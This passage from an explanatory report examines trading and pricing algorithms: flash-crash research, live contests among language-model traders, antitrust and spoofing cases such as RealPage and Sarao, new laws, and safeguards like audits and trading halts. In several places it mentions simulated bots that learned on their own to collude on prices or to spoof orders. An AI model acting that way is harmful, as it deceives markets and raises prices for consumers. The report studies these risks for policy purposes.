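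Euromoney's *Securities trading* describes the official account, in which sales by the fund's program led high-speed traders to sell too. With few other buyers, they traded among themselves in a "hot-potato" effect. Several market participants told the magazine that the fund's sale did not cause the crash.

The CFTC gave Kirilenko and colleagues records of every E-mini trade with account identifiers, so they could examine the high-speed traders directly. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and divided them by how much they traded into high-speed traders and slower market makers. They then compared each group's behaviour during the crash with its behaviour over the previous three days.

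The high-speed traders kept to their usual pattern during the crash, tending to buy in the same seconds as the price rose and sell in the same seconds as it fell. The slower market makers, who normally help to steady prices by doing the opposite, changed their pattern. The two groups never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

This shows that the high-speed traders did not suddenly change how they traded, but they may still have made the fall worse. A habit that does not disrupt the market on a normal day can do damage when one large seller sells regardless of price. On the three earlier days, the price typically rose in the second after high-speed traders had bought. They often took the last contracts on offer at the old price before slower traders could update their orders, so they could profit at those traders' expense even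 in a calm market.

Later research also disagreed about the type of orders the fund placed. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this type. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the regulators said they were satisfied that the seller was only hedging. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. Prosecutors later charged a trader with spoofing the same market on the day of the crash.

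None of these accounts requires the bots to have cooperated. Programs with separate and fairly ordinary goals were enough to cause the 2010 crash, whereas the bots in the bubbles simulated by Dou and colleagues learned a joint plan and profited from it.

### Language models with trading accounts

The traders of 2010 used specialised software, but since 2025 several public contests have let general-purpose language models trade on live markets. Live trading is a fairer test than replaying old prices, because a model's training data may include what happened next.

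The start-up Nof1 ran the first round of Alpha Arena, its trading contest for LLMs, in autumn 2025 with cryptocurrencies, as Protos reported in *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. A later round used US technology shares, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor carried in 2026. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* by Jiang, Li and colleagues describes a contest that the University of Hong Kong's business school started in April 2026, in which AI agents traded mainly currencies.

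| | Alpha Arena, first round | Alpha Arena, later round | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 8, in four contests | 10 |
| Starting money per model | $10,000 | $10,000 per contest | $100,000 |
| Duration | just over two weeks | two weeks | six weeks |
| Results | from +22% (Qwen) to −63% (ChatGPT) | 6 of 32 profitable, about −33% overall | from +9.9% (Qwen) to −15.1% (DeepSeek) |
| Examples of trades per model | 38 (Claude), 238 (Gemini) | 158 (Grok), 1,418 (Qwen) | about 200 (Grok), over 1,000 (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini) |

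Together, the six models in the first round lost 28% of their money, partly because of trading costs. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and still made a profit of $2,232, while Gemini paid $1,331 and lost $5,671. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that in Hong Kong, too, the models that traded most did not earn the most.

The rankings are weak evidence of skill. About a week before the first round ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but they then lost most of the gain. DeepSeek finished second in that round and last in Hong Kong, although the two contests used different markets and probably different versions of the model. When many models make risky bets, one will usually do well by luck. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

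The results also come from agents with limited data and tools. Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, says a language model needs a sophisticated data platform around it to have a chance. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital has found no trading bot with a lasting edge. He also expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it, so the public record may leave out the most successful bots.

### Ten traders that barely meet

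These contests put rival AI models in the same market, but their accounts were too small for them to affect each other much. In Kyle's model, two traders have a reason to hold back because each one's orders worsen the price the other gets. The ten Hong Kong accounts started with $1 million in total, in a currency market where trillions of dollars change hands every day, so each AI model would have earned practically the same if the other nine had never taken part. An Alpha Arena account is even smaller, and the sell program of May 2010 was worth 410,000 times as much.

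An agent with so little influence on prices can't punish a rival or share in a cartel's profit, however clever it is. If it trades cautiously, it does so for some reason other than collusion. The contests therefore can't confirm or refute the simulations in which trading bots learned to collude by trading cautiously.

In one of the four later Alpha Arena contests, the models could see how their rivals were performing. Grok had the best result of the round in that contest. But this was a single result, and Grok also traded far less than some of its competitors, so the information about rivals may not have affected its performance.

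The contests offer some evidence on herding, the risk that similar bots will all buy or sell at once. Given identical instructions, the models behaved very differently. Claude mostly bet on rising prices in both Alpha Arena rounds, while Gemini readily bet on falling ones. A market with several companies' models might therefore be less prone to one-sided trading than we would expect from their similar training. But each contest used only one copy of each model, so the results can't show what would happen if thousands of customers gave the same model similar instructions.

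Observing coordination among AI agents in a real market would require records like the ones Kirilenko and colleagues had, which link every trade to the accounts of its buyer and seller. Even those records don't identify the software behind an account, so the researchers had to classify traders by their behaviour. Two accounts that sell at the same moment may be running the same model, reacting to the same news or raising cash.

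## Court cases, rules and proposed safeguards

A regulator that could identify every bot in a market might still have no legal case, because competition cases depend on an agreement between rivals and market manipulation cases usually depend on intent. Two pricing bots that learn to keep prices high may never exchange a message. Byrd's simulated agent learned to spoof only because spoofing was profitable.

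### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms can legally watch and match their rivals' prices, even if every firm in the market does so and customers pay more. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. The EU and the UK also ban "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, but the firms must still have had some direct or indirect contact.

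Economists and courts define collusion differently. Calvano and colleagues' bots punished price cuts, which economists count as collusion, but sellers whose bots did this would probably be acting legally if the sellers had no contact with each other. Two sellers who agree on a price and then secretly undercut each other break US law even if customers never pay more.

The US ban on spoofing requires intent, but a 2011 CFTC rule also covers reckless deception, so a firm that noticed its bot spoofing and left it running might still be liable. EU and UK regulators don't have to prove intent to penalise orders that are likely to give misleading signals, which makes their rules easier to apply to a bot that learned to spoof without being programmed to.

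### Poster sellers who automated their agreement

David Topkins was an executive at a company that sold posters and framed art on Amazon. In 2013 he and some competitors agreed to fix the prices of certain posters, then chose pricing algorithms to carry out the agreement. Topkins wrote code for his company's software. The Justice Department charged him in 2015, and he pleaded guilty in federal court in California and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

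This case depended entirely on human intent, because the sellers broke the law by agreeing on prices and would have been just as guilty if they had changed the prices by hand. In 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined the poster seller Trod £163,371 for a similar arrangement. Trod and a competitor had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used repricing software to keep to the deal.

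### RealPage and its landlords

The RealPage case is closer to the problem of learning bots because landlords didn't have to negotiate rents with each other. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement between RealPage and the landlords that used its software. One was to share confidential data, such as new leases and expected occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The other was to use software that aligned their pricing. The software's "guardrails" overrode the ordinary calculation in ways that tended to push rents up.

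The government did not have to show that algorithms can agree with each other, because each landlord had signed a contract with RealPage. It also relied on what people knew, alleging in its complaint that RealPage and landlords explained the software's effect on rents with the saying that a rising tide raises all ships, and that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings.

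The federal case against RealPage ended without a trial when a federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The deal did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV. Renters had sued separately, and a court in Tennessee approved settlements in their case by mid-October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

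A group of states is still suing RealPage and rejects the company's argument that the federal settlement makes their lawsuit pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords also remains open, but a judge cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

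Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels that licensed the same pricing software from the company Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case, finding that the licences themselves did not restrain competition. The guests did not argue on appeal that the hotels had conspired with each other. Using the same software as a competitor is therefore not enough to break the law, at least in the western states that this court covers.

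### A spoofer and his programmer

Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, was charged with having spoofed the market on the day of the 2010 flash crash. His program placed large sell orders above the market price and moved them whenever the price approached, so that nobody would accept them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in Chicago in 2016. In 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

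Sarao admitted his intent, and his trading program was also evidence of it, because a trader who wants to sell has no reason to keep moving sell orders away from the market price. Another trader, Michael Coscia, denied wrongdoing and went to trial. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted orders that would act like a decoy, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for Sarao, but proving Sarao's intent did not prove that Thakkar shared it. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury deadlocked on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

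### Bots that fell into a trap on Ethereum

On Ethereum, a public blockchain, some bots watch for other people's pending purchases. When a bot detects a large one, it buys the same token first and sells it just after the purchase raises the price. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited this behavior to target the bots.

According to prosecutors, the brothers proposed purchases of thinly traded tokens as bait, and the bots prepared to buy the tokens first. The brothers also ran validators, computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to the blockchain. A relay is supposed to keep a block's contents private until the validator has committed to the block. When their turn came, the brothers sent the relay false data, obtained the block's contents early and rearranged the trades. The bots bought the tokens but could not resell them, and the brothers gained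 about $25 million within 12 seconds.

The three-week fraud trial of two MIT-educated brothers ended in a mistrial (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both in November 2026. She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires, and added that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). According to Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, the false data was not a material misrepresentation because it had no effect on how the relay behaved.

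The acquittal should end the prosecution on these charges. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, the government can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked.

Prosecutors said that the brothers had planned the scheme for months, so the problem was not a lack of human intent. A year earlier, a court had overturned on similar grounds the wire fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had manipulated a token's price to borrow from the trading platform Mango Markets. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the platform had no rules against manipulation and did not formally require borrowers to repay, so the court found no false statement. The court also found that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place.

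### Rules from 2025 and 2026

Several legislatures have changed what plaintiffs or regulators must prove, or what software firms may use.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, Assembly Bill 325 | in force since January 2026 | Bans using shared pricing software that draws on competitors' data as part of a conspiracy, and coercing others to adopt its prices. Plaintiffs no longer have to rule out independent action when they file a case. |
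| New York, rent-setting law | in force since December 2025 | Bars landlords from setting rents through software that combines several owners' data to make recommendations. |
| US Senate, Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act | bill introduced in January 2025 | Would let courts presume an agreement in some cases where pricing algorithms use competitors' nonpublic data. |
| EU, changes to securities-market rules | deadline for national laws September 2025 | Extends exchanges' duties to halt trading in emergencies and requires them to publish how they decide. |
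| UK, Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | digital-market powers since January 2025 | Lets the CMA require firms to run tests when it oversees the most powerful digital companies. |

The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing, but not ordinary retail pricing or securities trading.

None of these measures alone would make it illegal for two separately built bots to learn from public data to charge high prices. The US laws mainly target shared software and pooled information, as the RealPage settlement does.

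### Limits on data sharing

RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when it calculates a rent. It may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Existing models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state, and future models trained on confidential data may estimate them only at the national level. For a new building with too little history, RealPage may use data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area, but it may not use the same data for competing owners.

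Bichler and colleagues' experiments support limiting information, but they hid prices that any customer could see. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments also reached high prices without any confidential data. Hiding public prices from bots would be hard to enforce and would harm customers if they could no longer compare offers.

Shared software can also align prices without pooled data. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that supports strong competition enforcement, gives an example in which RealPage recommends a 20% rent increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord knows that its competitors have probably received the same advice, so it can raise its rents by 10% with less fear of being undercut. The example doesn't include a reason why one landlord wouldn't charge less. But if several prices could be stable, a common recommendation could help landlords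 settle on a high one.

The institute also warns that a landlord could collect competitors' confidential data and enter them into the software. The Justice Department says RealPage may not pass such data on to others, but that restriction would not stop the landlord from using them to set its own rents. RealPage can also combine old confidential data with current local rents from public sources such as the property site Zillow.

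RealPage's lawyer argued that pooled data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Calder-Wang and Kim's recession results support part of this argument, but the pair also found that coordination raised rents. Limiting the use of recent local data could weaken both effects. The American Antitrust Institute asks why RealPage would accept limits that make its forecasts worse, and suspects that the company can work around them.

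### Variety among algorithms

Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant coordination across different programs, which is the best real-market evidence for variety as a safeguard. Keppo and colleagues' experiments with unequal sellers also support it.

A rule that only required competitors to use different brands of software could easily fail to prevent collusion, since mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce it in Lee's markets.

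Requiring competitors to use different programs could force some firms to use a worse product. A limit on how many competitors could use one program would also penalise a supplier for having good software. The proposed settlement with Pinnacle, a large apartment manager that used RealPage's software, is narrower. It would bar Pinnacle from agreeing with competitors to use a particular program, as the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains. Competitors could still all choose the same one independently.

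### Testing before deployment

Tran and Yu's audit gives regulators a way to test whether a bot punishes undercutting. EU and UK rules already require firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. The tests mainly check for malfunctions and disorderly trading, so a bot that holds back its trading without causing disruption could pass.

A bot could also pass a fair test and learn to collude later. Calvano and colleagues' trained bots coordinated little with unfamiliar partners at first, but much more once they resumed learning. A test on the first day with a new partner would have missed the later coordination, so regulators would need to repeat the test after the bot had traded with its actual rivals for some time.

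Testing could also flag lawful price matching. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price would respond strongly to every cut, much like a bot that enforces a cartel. If failing the test were illegal, the shop would have to abandon a common and legal policy. It makes more sense to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, although an investigation still costs small firms a larger share of their sales than it costs large firms.

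The Justice Department's settlement with Pinnacle would let officials inspect the code of the company's own pricing software. An inspection should reveal a rule that uses forbidden data, but it would reveal much less about a language model.

### Liability for the firm that uses the bot

Firms choose a bot's goal, its data and often its prompt. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, small changes in the prompt had a large effect on prices. This supports holding the firm responsible, since it can test different prompts and earns the extra profit.

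The Pinnacle settlement shows what such responsibility could involve. A supplier would have to certify that its software meets the data limits. If it did not, Pinnacle would have to accept an outside monitor while it used that software. Staff who oversee pricing would declare, under penalty of perjury, that they had not shared sensitive data with competitors or agreed with them on software. These duties would make it harder for a firm to blame its supplier. But a firm could meet all of them and still use a bot that had learned by itself to keep prices high, because the duties cover data and contact with competitors, not the price.

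Extending liability to that bot would reopen an old dispute about human sellers. In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner argued that courts can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how competitors will respond to its prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who knowingly keep prices high together have in effect agreed to do so, and that courts could punish them for it. Bots weaken Turner's objection somewhat, since a court could order a firm to remove rivals' prices from a program's inputs. But the program then couldn't respond when a competitor cut its price for ordinary reasons.

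Liability deters firms only if they expect to pay more than they gain. The renters' settlements are worth a little over a quarter of the $1.3 billion that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies for a single year. The comparison is rough because the two figures don't cover exactly the same renters or period, but it suggests that compensation alone may not remove the incentive.

### Trading halts

Prices recovered after the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash, which supports the use of trading halts. The Dow fell about 9% that day, but the market-wide halt in force at the time required a fall of at least 10%. US exchanges now pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% before 3:25 pm, and they pause individual shares after smaller sudden moves. Market-wide pauses occurred four times in March 2020.

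Trading halts give people time to check whether a program has malfunctioned or a news report is false. They don't stop traders from colluding by trading less aggressively, because this makes prices move less. A bot that earns a small profit from each manipulative round trip, or a bubble that grows over weeks, would also rarely trigger a halt.

Critics object that halts also stop honest traders from reacting to news, and that a halt can speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it ended trading early on two days. Halts need someone with the authority to stop trading, and on Ethereum no exchange operator could have done so during the 12 seconds in which the bots lost their money.
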